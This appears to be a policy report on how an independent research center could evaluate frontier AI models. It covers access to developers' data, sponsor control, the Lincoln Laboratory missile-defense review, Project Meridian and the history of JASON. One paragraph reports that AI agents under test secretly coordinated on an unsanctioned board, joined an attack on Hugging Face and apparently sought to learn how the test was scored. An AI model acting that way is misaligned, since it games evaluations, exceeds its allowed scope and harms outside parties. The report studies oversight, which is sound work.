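| Training data, source code and checkpoints (copies saved during training) | When a behavior appeared, and whether test questions were in the training data | How the finished model behaves in use |
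| The weights | How the model behaves in tests the company cannot watch, or after further training | How the company uses the model internally |

In the earlier example of a model that might help an attacker shut down a power grid, the released version might refuse to write the attack code. The adviser could not tell whether the model is unable to write it or a filter is blocking it. Testing a version without safeguards would answer that. The adviser would then have to try to bypass the released version's safeguards to estimate how much of that ability an outsider could reach. An agency needs both results, because the first alone might lead it to overestimate the danger and the second alone would leave it relying on a filter that somebody may later break.

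Even thorough testing of finished models would miss dangers inside a company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, not stealing the answers. Nobody could have discovered that by using a released model, because the evidence was in records of what the agents had written and done.

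Weights are the most sensitive item in the table, because anyone who stole them would have the model itself. A center that held a copy would be another place to steal them from, and it would need expensive computers to run them. For most questions, it could work on the company's machines instead. The main drawback would be that the company could see the tests and might train later models to pass them.

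### What developers grant now

The Commerce Department's AI testing office has the broadest set of agreements. It was founded as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now called CAISSI. In May 2026, when it was still called CAISI, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the total rose to five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

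The agreements let the office test models before release and study them afterwards, including in classified settings. The office had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and said that developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This access covers the first three rows of the table. The announcement did not mention internal logs, training data or weights.

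The developers entered these agreements by choice, and the office announced no penalty for a company that stops sending models. The announcement calls any changes a company makes after a bad result "voluntary product improvements". The government can also change the terms, and it had already renegotiated the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the priorities of the new commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan.

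Britain's AI Security Institute shows how quickly such access can stop and start. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with the institute before release. According to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), the Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed that decision. The institute's access depended on goodwill, so a request from the US government was enough to put it in doubt.

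Private evaluators have been getting closer to AI companies' internal records. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published reports on it alongside OpenAI's own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Their investigation covered one incident after the fact and gave neither group a continuing right to examine company records.

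In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). These were public pledges, which a company can drop with some damage to its reputation.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four evaluators, described in IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, they may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible. This covers most of the kinds of access in the table other than the weights, and is far more than CAISSI's announcement describes.

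- Apollo Research is to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, using training data and records of flagged behavior.
- METR will run two assessments, of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and of monitoring, centered on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
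- Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

OpenAI decides what "each evaluation needs", so the evaluators' view still depends on the company they are assessing.

OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord that it and five other companies signed in September 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the signatories agreed at a December meeting to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The companies will choose and pay the auditors, who will therefore have much the same conflict of interest as a consultancy with AI clients.

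### Would FFRDC status open these doors?

FFRDC status does not by itself give a center access to AI companies' proprietary data, though people sometimes cite such access as a reason for the government to use an FFRDC to assess frontier AI. The Federal Acquisition Regulation governs contracts between agencies and their contractors, and it does not require AI companies to disclose anything. A new center would have to ask OpenAI or Anthropic for access to an unreleased model, just as METR does.

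ASIAS, the FAA's program for sharing aviation safety data, is good evidence that FFRDC status does not by itself secure access to company data. MITRE's aviation center was an FFRDC working for the FAA, which certifies every American airline. That gave it a much stronger position than an AI center would have. Even so, the FAA could not require airlines to share the data, and MITRE had to sign a memorandum with each one. AI developers also do not insist on FFRDC status, since the four evaluators to which OpenAI promised "deep access" are not FFRDCs.

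A center's federal status gives it access to information the government already has. It could study intelligence on how foreign hackers use AI, and it could see CAISI's test results if developers' agreements allow CAISI to share them with contractors. When an agency buys an AI system, it could write testing rights into the contract, and the results would then count as supplier data that a center could examine. Developers could refuse to sell on those terms, but some might accept them to avoid losing government business.

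Because federally funded research centers are banned from competing, AI developers have one less reason to refuse to share secrets with them. A center is also likely to have secure rooms and staff with security clearances already.

However, a federally funded research center must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor. An AI developer might fear that secrets it shares with the center would reach officials who could regulate or sue it, or who answer to people it did not expect. CAISI's staff now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). METR has no such sponsor, so companies may be more willing to give it access.

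The aviation program dealt with this fear by keeping the data from most of the FAA. An AI center could do the same and collect reports of near-misses that developers would not send to a regulator. This arrangement would work poorly for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release, because the officials deciding would need to see the results. A center that did both jobs would have to keep them separate and convince developers that they were separate.

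## Who pays the adviser: independence from the sponsor

An AI center that kept secrets from its sponsor would fail at one of the main jobs of a federally funded research center, which is to tell the agency what it has learned. But the sponsor has its own interests. Suppose the Defense Department has bought an AI system that helps analysts choose targets, and senior officials have praised it in public. A center with no products and no shares in any AI company then finds that the system fails whenever the enemy changes its camouflage. The center is independent of the sellers, but it also needs independence from the sponsor, meaning that it can give the paying agency and others unwelcome findings without losing its position. That independence determines whether the center can report the failure and whether anyone outside the department will hear of it.

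The FFRDC rules protect a center's independence from commercial interests far better than its independence from its sponsor. They require "objectivity and independence" in general terms, but the specific bans concern business: a center may not compete with private firms or have organizational conflicts of interest. Rival firms help enforce these bans, since they have every reason to complain if a center bids for a contract or advises on a product its parent sells. They have no such commercial reason to complain when an official quietly drops a study, and few people would know it had happened. The agency head who decides whether to renew the agreement also judges whether the center has stayed objective.

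The regulation protects a center's independence from its sponsor mainly through the length of their relationship. Gallo lists objectivity and independence, along with expertise and quick responses, among the things a long relationship is supposed to preserve. The case for giving judges long terms is similar, since people who do not fear for their jobs can be frank. But a center, unlike a judge, depends for its funding on a party with a stake in its conclusions.

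### How a sponsor can steer a center

The sponsor probably has the most influence through its power to approve tasks. At the Defense Department, the primary sponsor must approve every piece of a center's work before it goes on contract, and GAO sees agency approval of yearly research plans as the way to keep a center within its mission. This protects taxpayers from a center that takes on whatever work it can find, but it also lets officials choose the questions. A sponsor that wants good news about the targeting system can ask whether the software meets the contract's specifications without asking whether those specifications cover a change of camouflage, so it doesn't need to pressure anyone to change a finding.

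Not renewing the agreement seems a more severe threat, but it is seldom credible, at least for the big centers. Associated Universities, for example, has run the National Radio Astronomy Observatory since 1956. In 2009 NASA's inspector general found that the agency had not assessed possible competitors, as the regulation requires, before continuing with the operator of its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. GAO reported in 2008 that the Defense Department still awarded its FFRDC contracts without competition, though it had begun to review the centers in more detail before renewing them.

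The Energy Department has used competition more often, because Congress required it in yearly spending laws from fiscal 1998 to fiscal 2009 unless the secretary granted a waiver. In 2009 the department estimated that a competition took about 18 months of staff time and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million. It also concluded that in most cases the new contractors had performed no better than the old ones. An agency that expects so little from changing operators will rarely do it, which gives operators some freedom to be frank but also some freedom to be mediocre.

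Small advisers have less protection. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its contract with JASON, which was far easier to give up than an engineering center with thousands of staff.

The staff-year ceiling puts less visible pressure on the centers. The Defense Department divides the staff time that Congress allows it among its centers. Centers are paid for staff time, so each center's share in effect caps its income from the department. The Defense Business Board wrote in 2016 that it was "not clear how much rigor" went into the division. A center could therefore lose part of its share after an unwelcome report and never learn whether the report was the reason. Because the department wants more work than the ceiling allows, officials can also postpone an awkward study by citing a shortage of staff time, and the shortage may be real.

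Congress meant the ceiling to control growth and to make the department decide what it needs most. Nothing in the public record shows that officials have used it to punish a center.

A center can protect itself by finding other clients, since the ceiling does not apply to work for other agencies. A center that depends on one office for funding is in a weaker position than one with three sponsors who disagree. But the rules also subject outside work to extra scrutiny, because critics see a center that takes on new clients as drifting from its purpose. The Energy Department, for instance, requires an in-depth review before one of its science laboratories can take on outside work above 20% of its operating budget.

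The sponsor also controls who may read the results. Only the government can declassify its secrets, so a center that finds a flaw in a classified system cannot tell the public and, in Congress, can tell only members and staff authorized to see such material. Even for unclassified work, defense contracts usually forbid the contractor to release information without the contracting officer's approval, with an exception for basic research. RAND publishes a great deal under such rules, but outsiders cannot tell from published reports what has been left out.

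### Too much control and too little knowledge

The Energy Department's laboratories have long made the opposite complaint, that their sponsor meddles in everything. The three think tanks that criticized the department's site offices in 2013 wanted to return to what they saw as the original arrangement, in which the government sets the direction and provides the money, and the laboratory decides how to do the work. They supported punishing a laboratory that failed, and dismissing its contractor if necessary, but objected to routinely imposing new rules on every laboratory after one made a mistake.

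The department had reasons for its rules. In 2000 two computer hard drives went missing at Los Alamos. In 2004 the laboratory shut down for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, after classified data was mishandled and a laser accident partly blinded a student. Since 2002 the department has tried to rely less on checking individual decisions and more on each laboratory's own system for finding problems. The National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises agencies on management, broadly supported the change in 2013 but warned that some laboratories' systems were less mature than others. It said the department should verify that the systems caught problems in advance.

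Most of this dispute is about safety, hiring and spending. A sponsor can insist on approving every building repair without interfering with the scientists' conclusions, and it can suppress a report while leaving the managers alone. Suppressing reports is worse for an AI adviser, but heavy oversight would also do damage, because a center that needed three signatures to hire a machine-learning researcher would lose the candidate to a company.

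The Defense Department approves each task, but GAO reported in 2022 that the research and engineering office, which oversees the department's FFRDC program, did not receive yearly information on how well the centers performed. GAO thought such data would help the office spot duplicated work, move money, and judge whether the centers still served the department's priorities. It recommended that the department's next FFRDC policy require sponsoring offices to report this information every year.

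The gap matters for independence as well as efficiency, because a sponsor with no good measure of quality has to rely on impressions, and its impression of an adviser tends to suffer when the advice is unwelcome. In 2024, GAO found a related weakness at the Department of Homeland Security, which surveys the people who use its centers' work. The survey information was incomplete, and officials did not fully analyze the written comments. Even a complete survey would have the officials who commissioned a study grading it. Their ratings are a reasonable test of whether the study was useful, but they don't reliably show whether it was right.

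In June 2026 the Pentagon published a review of its research system. Investigators visited 30 sites, about a third of the total. They found the system fundamentally sound and did not recommend closing or merging institutions, according to Military Times' *The Pentagon's research infrastructure is 'deteriorating,' study finds* (2026). They blamed its problems on how authority, money and decisions move around the laboratories and centers.

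The department followed in October with a plan for new ways to measure the performance and effectiveness of its own laboratories, FFRDCs and UARCs. In the announcement, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, it promised different measures for different kinds of institution, results that auditors could check, and less reliance on counting activities. It will start with a limited pilot.

These are sensible aims, and they partly address GAO's complaint. But they emphasize "mission-relevant results", which leaders are to use when they allocate resources, and a study center's results can be hard to see. Anyone can see that a laboratory has built a better radar. If a study center persuades the Pentagon not to buy a radar, there is nothing to show for it, and if the Pentagon buys the radar anyway, the center may seem to have achieved nothing. Measuring how often the department adopts a center's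 recommendations would reward centers for guessing what officials want. The announcement did not settle how the department will score advice that it ignores, which is an important question for the study centers.

### Lincoln Laboratory and the 1997 sensor test

On June 24, 1997, the Pentagon flew an infrared sensor past a cluster of objects in space above the Pacific that included a mock warhead and decoys. The sensor was a candidate for a U.S. missile-defense interceptor, and the flight was meant to test how well it could see the objects, not to hit one. Boeing was the contractor for the sensor. TRW, another defense company, wrote the software that was supposed to tell the warhead from the decoys, and reported after the flight that the software had done so.

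Nira Schwartz, an engineer TRW had dismissed in 1996, had already sued the company, alleging that it had exaggerated what its software could do. The missile-defense program asked for a technical review from the Phase One Engineering Team, a standing pool of experts from FFRDCs and similar bodies. Scientists from Lincoln Laboratory took part. The reviewers found weaknesses in TRW's software but judged that it was well designed and worked properly. When they ran it themselves, they got essentially the same results as TRW. They expected it to succeed in a later interception if the targets behaved as predicted.

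Theodore Postol, a physicist and professor at MIT, which operates Lincoln, thought this was badly wrong. In May 2000 he wrote to the White House that the flight data showed the sensor could not do its job and that the program had hidden the failure. Part of his objection was that the sensor, far out in space, sees each object only as a point of light that flickers as the object turns. An enemy can change a decoy's flicker by altering its shape, spin or temperature, so software that relies on knowing the flicker in advance can be fooled. He also accused the reviewers of accepting an analysis that left out inconvenient data, and later accused MIT's leaders of failing to investigate.

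Two members of Congress asked GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, to examine the affair, and it issued two reports in early 2002. GAO found that the contractors had disclosed the main problems to the program in written reports between August 1997 and April 1998, which weakens the charge that they hid everything. But the problems were serious. The sensor often detected targets where there were none, and TRW based its claim of success on only about a third of the target signals the sensor had collected.

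GAO found that the reviewers had used the contractors' processed data instead of processing the raw flight data themselves, and had not developed their own reference data on what each object should look like. Their work therefore could not definitively prove or disprove TRW's claim. GAO did not accuse anyone at Lincoln of fraud.

In the laboratory's defense, its scientists answered the question they were given. They were asked to judge the software, they reported its weaknesses as well as its strengths, and they had nothing to gain from TRW's success. Postol would reply that a scientist asked to check a claim of success should notice that most of the signals are missing and refuse to endorse the result. Both positions are reasonable, and neither depends on anyone having lied. Because the sponsor chose the question and the contractor prepared the data, even honest scientists could produce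 a favorable review.

MIT then looked into what had happened in its own laboratory, and in 2002 a professor who had conducted a preliminary inquiry recommended a full investigation. The Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon office that ran the program, would not give MIT's investigators the classified material they needed, and by the end of 2004 MIT had concluded that it could not proceed. In 2006 MIT and the Defense Department agreed that the department would arrange an investigation instead.

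No public official finding has established misconduct by anyone at Lincoln. But in even a scrupulous investigation on those terms, the sponsor would choose the people judging a review done for it. Classification also hurt the laboratory, because its scientists could not publish evidence that might have cleared them. The FFRDC rules treat the operator as a separate party with a reputation to protect, yet it could not investigate its own center without the sponsor's consent.

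An AI center could make the same mistake even if no classified data were involved. If an agency asked it to confirm a developer's claim that a model had passed a safety test, and the center saw only the transcripts the developer had selected, it could check the arithmetic and miss the failures the developer had left out. The center would need the full logs and a task broad enough to let it ask for them.

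### Project Meridian

Project Meridian's sponsor has included people with products to sell in the study, unlike the sponsor at Lincoln, which shaped a review by people who had none.

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned a study of future warfare through MITRE, covering the weapons and technologies the military will need. He put it under Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, and named three co-directors: Elon Musk of SpaceX, Palmer Luckey of the weapons maker Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. The findings are due by January 28, 2027.

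Musk and Luckey have a stake in what the study recommends. SpaceX has won more than $8 billion in US defense contracts in 2026, and the Pentagon uses its chatbot, Grok, according to *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (2026), an NPR report carried by WXXI News. A former senior defense official told NPR that the study could recommend more drones and space systems, which the two men's companies build, and fewer tanks, which they do not. "They all want to sell stuff," said Richard Painter, who was chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush.

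The department replied that "MITRE is responsible for the analysis and recommendations" and would apply safeguards against conflicts of interest. The safeguards could be real if MITRE's staff treated the co-directors as witnesses, recorded what each of them stands to gain, and tested their claims as they would any vendor's. MITRE also stated in its public call for submissions that taking part would bring no advantage in government purchasing, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). That assurance addresses favoritism in a particular competition, but not the larger benefit to participants if the study persuades the Pentagon to buy more of what their companies make.

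MITRE may also have to contradict co-directors chosen by the head of its sponsor, the Defense Department, which pays for MITRE's largest center. An analyst there who thinks drones are overrated would have to say so to a drone maker who has influence with the defense secretary. MITRE may well do this, and the final report will give some evidence either way, but nothing in the FFRDC rules helps it do so.

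#### When does a contractor's panel become a federal committee?

On November 2 three watchdog groups, Public Citizen, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) and Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), sued the department, Hegseth and Michael. They argue in their *Complaint* (2026) that Project Meridian is an advisory committee under FACA, and that the department has ignored the law by running it without a charter, open meetings and records, or a balanced membership. They want the court to cancel the memorandum that created the project, stop its work until it complies, and bar the department from using any recommendations it makes in the meantime.

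FACA covers a group that an agency "established or utilized" to get advice, and courts have read both words narrowly. In another case that Public Citizen lost, the Supreme Court held in 1989 that the law did not apply to an American Bar Association committee that rated candidates for federal judgeships, although the Justice Department relied on its ratings. The federal appeals court in Washington, whose decisions bind the judge in the Meridian case, has since held that an agency "utilizes" an outside group only if it actually manages or controls it. In 1999 the same court found that the law did not cover a panel of scientists reviewing a benzene study for the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency had paid for the panel and suggested some members, but a contractor had picked the members and run the panel.

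That precedent explains why the department stresses MITRE's role. If MITRE convened the experts and will write the conclusions, Meridian looks much like the benzene panel. The Dispute Index's case summary, *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026), reports the department's position that a center run by MITRE would manage the study and write the final report. MITRE's announcement, which MeriTalk quotes, describes outside experts who will meet regularly "to inform the development of strategic recommendations".

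The plaintiffs' best evidence is about how the group began, and on the public record they seem to have the stronger argument on that point. Hegseth commissioned the project in a memorandum, put his own under secretary in charge and announced the co-directors himself, whereas in the benzene case the contractor chose the panel. Scott Amey, POGO's general counsel, accused the department of trying to present the panel as "some kind of contractor-like service", which he said did not match the memorandum (Federal News Network, *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee*, 2026). The case may still depend on things outsiders cannot see, such as who sets the agenda, who can remove a member, and how much of the report MITRE's own analysts write.

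Those facts were also at issue on November 23, when Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the department to preserve the project's records. She called the project's activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public". The Pentagon had argued that it didn't need an order because it had already promised to keep the records. Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* reports that she regarded the promise as a request for trust without verification.

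Jackson was concerned partly about MITRE because nobody had shown the court the contractor's rules on keeping documents. The order covers emails, text messages, drafts, meeting notes and recordings, and submissions that MITRE received. It gave the department until November 25 to confirm that it had passed the order to its staff, the members and MITRE. Jackson then denied the plaintiffs' request for a preliminary injunction as moot. She did not decide whether FACA applies, and the order does not make any records public.

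An FFRDC may work in private because it is supposed to have no conflicts of interest, while an advisory committee may include people with conflicts because it is supposed to be balanced and largely open. If the department wins on the ground that MITRE is in charge, any agency could put company executives on a study, run it through an FFRDC, and keep it private despite their conflicts. An agency that wanted advice on AI safety rules could appoint the chief executives of three developers and no critics. If the plaintiffs win, agencies will have to be more careful when they appoint outsiders to a center's study, but the decision need not affect studies that a center's own staff carry out.

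### When Congress asks

Congress has traditionally been the one other powerful audience for a center in trouble with its sponsor. It funds the agencies, calls FFRDC researchers to testify, and can demand documents that an agency would rather withhold.

*Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*, a Newsweek report (Higham, 2026), describes an executive order that President Trump signed on November 20, 2026. Contractors and subcontractors must notify the White House and the relevant agency of any current or future congressional request about their communications or work with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that officials decide are covered by executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal deliberations confidential. A firm that disobeys could lose its contracts and be barred from future ones, though agencies must consider what penalty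 is appropriate and need not impose any.

The White House presented the order as a defense against members of Congress who harass private companies, according to *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have said they will investigate government contracts, including those of companies linked to the president's family. The order does not seem to have been aimed at research centers.

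But the order applies to all federal contractors, including RAND, MITRE and MIT. Suppose a committee asks MITRE whether its staff warned the Pentagon about the AI targeting system. MITRE would have to tell the White House about the question before answering it, and officials could instruct it to withhold the emails containing the warning. Presidents of both parties have used executive privilege against Congress. Courts can enforce limits on it, usually after a long fight, but a center that depends on one department for most of its income is unlikely to start one. How officials will apply the order to research centers is still unknown. They may never use it to suppress a technical finding, but the center's lawyers will have to allow for the possibility.

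### The case for staying close

People who run and use these centers tend to think an adviser needs some closeness to its sponsor, and they have a good argument. Officials listen to advisers they know. An outside critic can publish an excellent report that reaches the agency a month after the decision, or that misunderstands what the agency was trying to do. An adviser who has worked with the same office for ten years knows when the decision will be made, who will make it, and which objections will matter.

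Mark Peters, MITRE's chief executive, argued in a post that because FFRDCs operate continuously, they can anticipate what a mission will need, build tools before anyone urgently needs them, and connect research with policy, purchasing and operations. ExecutiveBiz summarizes the post in *Mark Peters on Realigning S&T Orgs With National Missions* (2026). He was promoting his own kind of organization, but the point about continuity is sound, because a team formed to answer one question has to spend its first months learning what a permanent adviser already knows.

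Closeness to the sponsor can also make candor easier. An official may accept the judgment that a system will fail from an adviser who gives it in private and won't repeat it to a reporter, but might refuse to show the system at all to an adviser who was bound to publish. Lincoln's scientists could see classified material that Postol could not, and a program manager could act on their criticisms of the software the same week. Postol had no such route, and GAO's findings appeared only after a letter to the White House, a congressional request and almost two years.

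Outsiders cannot check this argument. Sponsors and centers both say that the hard conversations happen in private, and they may be right, but a center that had stopped having them would say the same. How much this matters depends on whose decision the advice serves. If the Pentagon wants to know which of two AI systems to buy, it has good reason to want the truth, because it will suffer much of the harm from a bad choice. The targeting system is a harder case, because the officials who have already praised it in public have a reason not to ask for the truth. A government testing office would have the same problem, as the White House's influence over CAISI shows. An adviser in that position needs someone other than its sponsor to be entitled to read its report.

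## JASON: part-time scientists who choose their own members

Most JASON members are university professors, so an agency that dislikes one of their reports cannot take away their jobs. They also choose JASON's new members and can decline to study a question. FFRDC staff have much less freedom, because their sponsor approves their work and pays most of their salaries. But JASON itself needs a government contract to pay its members and run its meetings, and Defense Department offices withdrew its contract in 2002 and again in 2019.

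### From a question to a report

A study starts with a question from a government agency. According to the science writer Ann Finkbeiner, who wrote a history of the group, the question must be well defined, specific, answerable and useful, and the answer must rest on equations and scientific first principles (*JASON past, present, and future*, Nature, 2011). JASON does not advise on policy, so an agency could ask whether a satellite would detect the heat of a missile launch, but not whether the United States should sign a missile treaty. Its leaders have also told sponsors that it cannot usefully do social science, which some agencies wanted in order to understand insurgents and terrorists.

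In 2011 five to ten agencies were sending JASON questions, and it had more requests than it could accept. Gerald Joyce, a biochemist who was about to become its chair, told Finkbeiner that the group works with the sponsor "to find the right study". Because JASON can ask for a better question or refuse a study, it has some protection against the narrow terms that Lincoln Laboratory's reviewers worked under in the missile-defense dispute.

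The agency then pays for the study by placing an order under MITRE's long-term Pentagon contract to manage JASON. The contract buys nothing by itself. Any agency can place an order under it, and each order works as a small contract of its own, as an official explained in the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*. The Census Bureau and the CIA could both use JASON this way without negotiating terms from scratch.

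Members usually meet in Washington for three days in spring to set the summer agenda, then spend about six weeks in La Jolla, California, from mid-June to early August. Agency staff and outside experts brief them, and the members debate the question among themselves and write the report. SNAC's *JASON Defense Advisory Group*, an entry in a catalog for archivists, places these sessions at General Atomics, a defense and energy contractor. That is an odd location for a group whose value lies in having no ties to sellers, though using a company's rooms does not give the company a say in the findings.

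MITRE coordinates the final report and delivers it to the agency that ordered it, which owns the report and decides who may read it. JASON is free to reach an unwelcome conclusion but has no more power than an FFRDC to publish it. Finkbeiner put the classified share of studies at between half and three-quarters, while the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports* puts it at about half. Agencies can also withhold unclassified reports. The Department of Agriculture refused to release a 2016 study on evaluating crop production, saying it was part of the department's internal deliberations. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA refused to release another 2016 study, "Counterspace", for the same reason and because it contained information under arms export controls.

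### What each feature protects, and what it costs

A steering committee of members decides who joins. Candidates need a strong research record, a tenured post at a research university and a willingness to give up much of their summer, according to a 2002 press report reposted by Information Security News. They must also be able to get a security clearance. Members can stay as long as they like unless the group's leaders ask them to go, though *Essentially Annihilated*, by the security research group Nautilus Institute, adds that they become less active senior advisers at 65.

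Because the members control admission, an agency cannot change JASON's advice by changing its membership. In December 2020 the Federation of American Scientists contrasted JASON with the Defense Business Board, to which the Trump administration had recently appointed political allies.

However, people tend to choose colleagues like themselves. JASON's founders were about 20 atomic physicists, all men. It began adding members from other fields in the 1970s, "after some acrimony" in Finkbeiner's words. When it took on biologists in the 1990s, it had to hold training sessions so that they and the physicists could understand each other, and some physicists learned to sequence DNA. The effort gave JASON a strong biology group, but in 2011 half its members were still physicists and only a tenth were women.

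The tenure rule also excludes most people who design products for a living. JASON may have relaxed it, because a 2019 NPR report on WAMC, *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*, described members as working in private industry as well as at universities. There is no public list of members, and few identify themselves, so outsiders cannot check whether someone advising on a technology also consults for a company that sells it.

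One sponsor told Finkbeiner that giving JASON an unworkable technology was like "throwing raw meat to a lion". Members can be this blunt because they have university salaries. JASON paid them $850 a day in 2004, so someone who worked five days a week for six weeks would have earned about $25,500. According to Finkbeiner, they could have made ten times as much advising industry. Without the JASON contract, they would lose a modest extra income and some interesting company.

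Professors also have laboratories to run and families to see, so some come to La Jolla for only four days a week or skip a summer. Members call this problem the "sticking coefficient". Joyce's predecessor as chair had to worry about it as much as about sponsors, because JASON's method depends on long arguments among people in the same room. If all 70 current members stayed for the full six weeks, they would put in about eight person-years of work. JASON typically does 10 to 15 studies a year, so each would get between six and ten months of one person's time. A RAND study can take longer than that, and a MITRE engineering project can occupy hundreds of people.

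With so little time, JASON does little hands-on work. It occasionally runs experiments, but it mostly judges data and designs that other people have produced. That works well for questions that physics can settle on paper, such as whether a sensor could ever detect a particular faint signal, but much less well for finding out why a complicated system keeps failing, because someone has to take the system apart.

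Security clearances let JASON's members see classified government information. They regard classified science as their specialty, because an agency cannot send such work out for ordinary peer review and a small closed community can convince itself of mistaken ideas. But a clearance does not give them access to a company's files, so JASON would need an AI developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

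The right to decline questions keeps an agency from using JASON's name to endorse a decision it has already made. In practice, this right is limited because JASON is paid study by study. "We operate on billable hours," Joyce told Finkbeiner. JASON can refuse any one question, but if it refused most of them, it could not pay for the summer.

### Founders and hosts

JASON grew out of the alarm that followed the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957. In 1958 the physicist John Wheeler and two colleagues ran a summer program on military problems, and several younger physicists wanted a permanent group. They planned it in December 1959 and began work in 1960 with money from what is now DARPA. Mildred Goldberger, whose husband was a founder, disliked the Pentagon's name for it, Project Sunrise, and suggested Jason, after the Greek hero.

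JASON has always had a host organization because it has never been a business that could easily sign a government contract itself. The first host was the Institute for Defense Analyses, followed by SRI, a research institute in California, in the early 1970s, and later by MITRE. The host handles money, travel, clearances and secure rooms, while the members choose one another and do the science, so changing hosts did not mean changing members.

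JASON's work on the Vietnam War drew protests, and some members who opposed the war left. From the 1970s the group also took questions from the CIA, NASA, the Energy Department and the Navy. By 2011 no single agency supplied most of its work. But all the customers still paid through one Pentagon contract, so one office could stop JASON's work for all of them.

### The break with DARPA

In late 2001 DARPA, which managed that contract, told JASON to admit three people it had chosen, two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON's members refused because they concluded that the three did not meet their standards. DARPA then canceled its $1.5 million agreement, which provided nearly half of the group's budget of about $3.5 million and through which the group received the rest, according to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002).

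A DARPA spokesperson said JASON was too focused on physics and could not adjust to the world after the Cold War. Roy Schwitters, a physicist and JASON member, called that "nonsense" and pointed to the biologists, chemists, computer scientists and engineers who had joined. Several members thought DARPA wanted some control over the group's agenda. DARPA would not discuss the dispute over membership, so its motive remains uncertain.

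The complaint about physics had some merit, since only 19 of about 50 members came from other fields at around that time, by the Nautilus Institute's count. But DARPA could have told JASON which skills it needed and let the members find people who had them. In 2011, Joyce similarly planned to ask regular sponsors what expertise they most wanted. By naming individuals instead, DARPA turned a reasonable request into a dispute over who controlled the group.

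Members and supporters called and wrote to officials, and Representative Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat, sent letters to House leaders, which AIP published in *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002). The defense secretary's office asked the Pentagon research office above DARPA to consider whether to keep the group. That office signed a $3.3 million contract on May 10, 2002, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002), and JASON met in La Jolla that summer as usual to work on about 15 studies.

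Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019) reports that MITRE began managing JASON with this settlement. Physics Today reported at the time that MITRE had also managed the previous contract, and Physics Today's account is more likely to be right.

Finkbeiner concluded that a government wanting disinterested advice needs an adviser "independent enough to divorce you". She also thought JASON now seemed secure. The episode supports her first point better than the second. The members could refuse because they had other jobs, but JASON survived because a more senior official wanted to keep it.

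### The Pentagon lets the contract lapse

The next threat came from the same research office that had rescued JASON in 2002, by then led by Mike Griffin, an under secretary of defense. The five-year contract with MITRE was due to end on March 31, 2019. The Pentagon had started arranging a similar contract to replace it in November 2018. It asked for bids and planned to announce the winner in mid-March, but canceled the competition on March 28.

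The Pentagon told MITRE in a letter that its research office now needed only one study, so a contract for many did not make "economic sense", according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program*. Inside Defense reported that the program had cost about $35 million over five years. A spokesperson told Defense News that the department remained committed to independent advice and wanted full value for every taxpayer dollar.

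Saving money alone seems a weak reason to drop a nearly finished competition three days before the old contract ran out. The program cost about $7 million a year, while the Pentagon was asking Congress for about $104 billion for research and engineering. The argument about cost has some merit, because JASON has fixed expenses, such as secure rooms and staff to manage clearances, and a single study would have to cover all of them. But other agencies were also ordering and paying for studies, and the change cut them off too.

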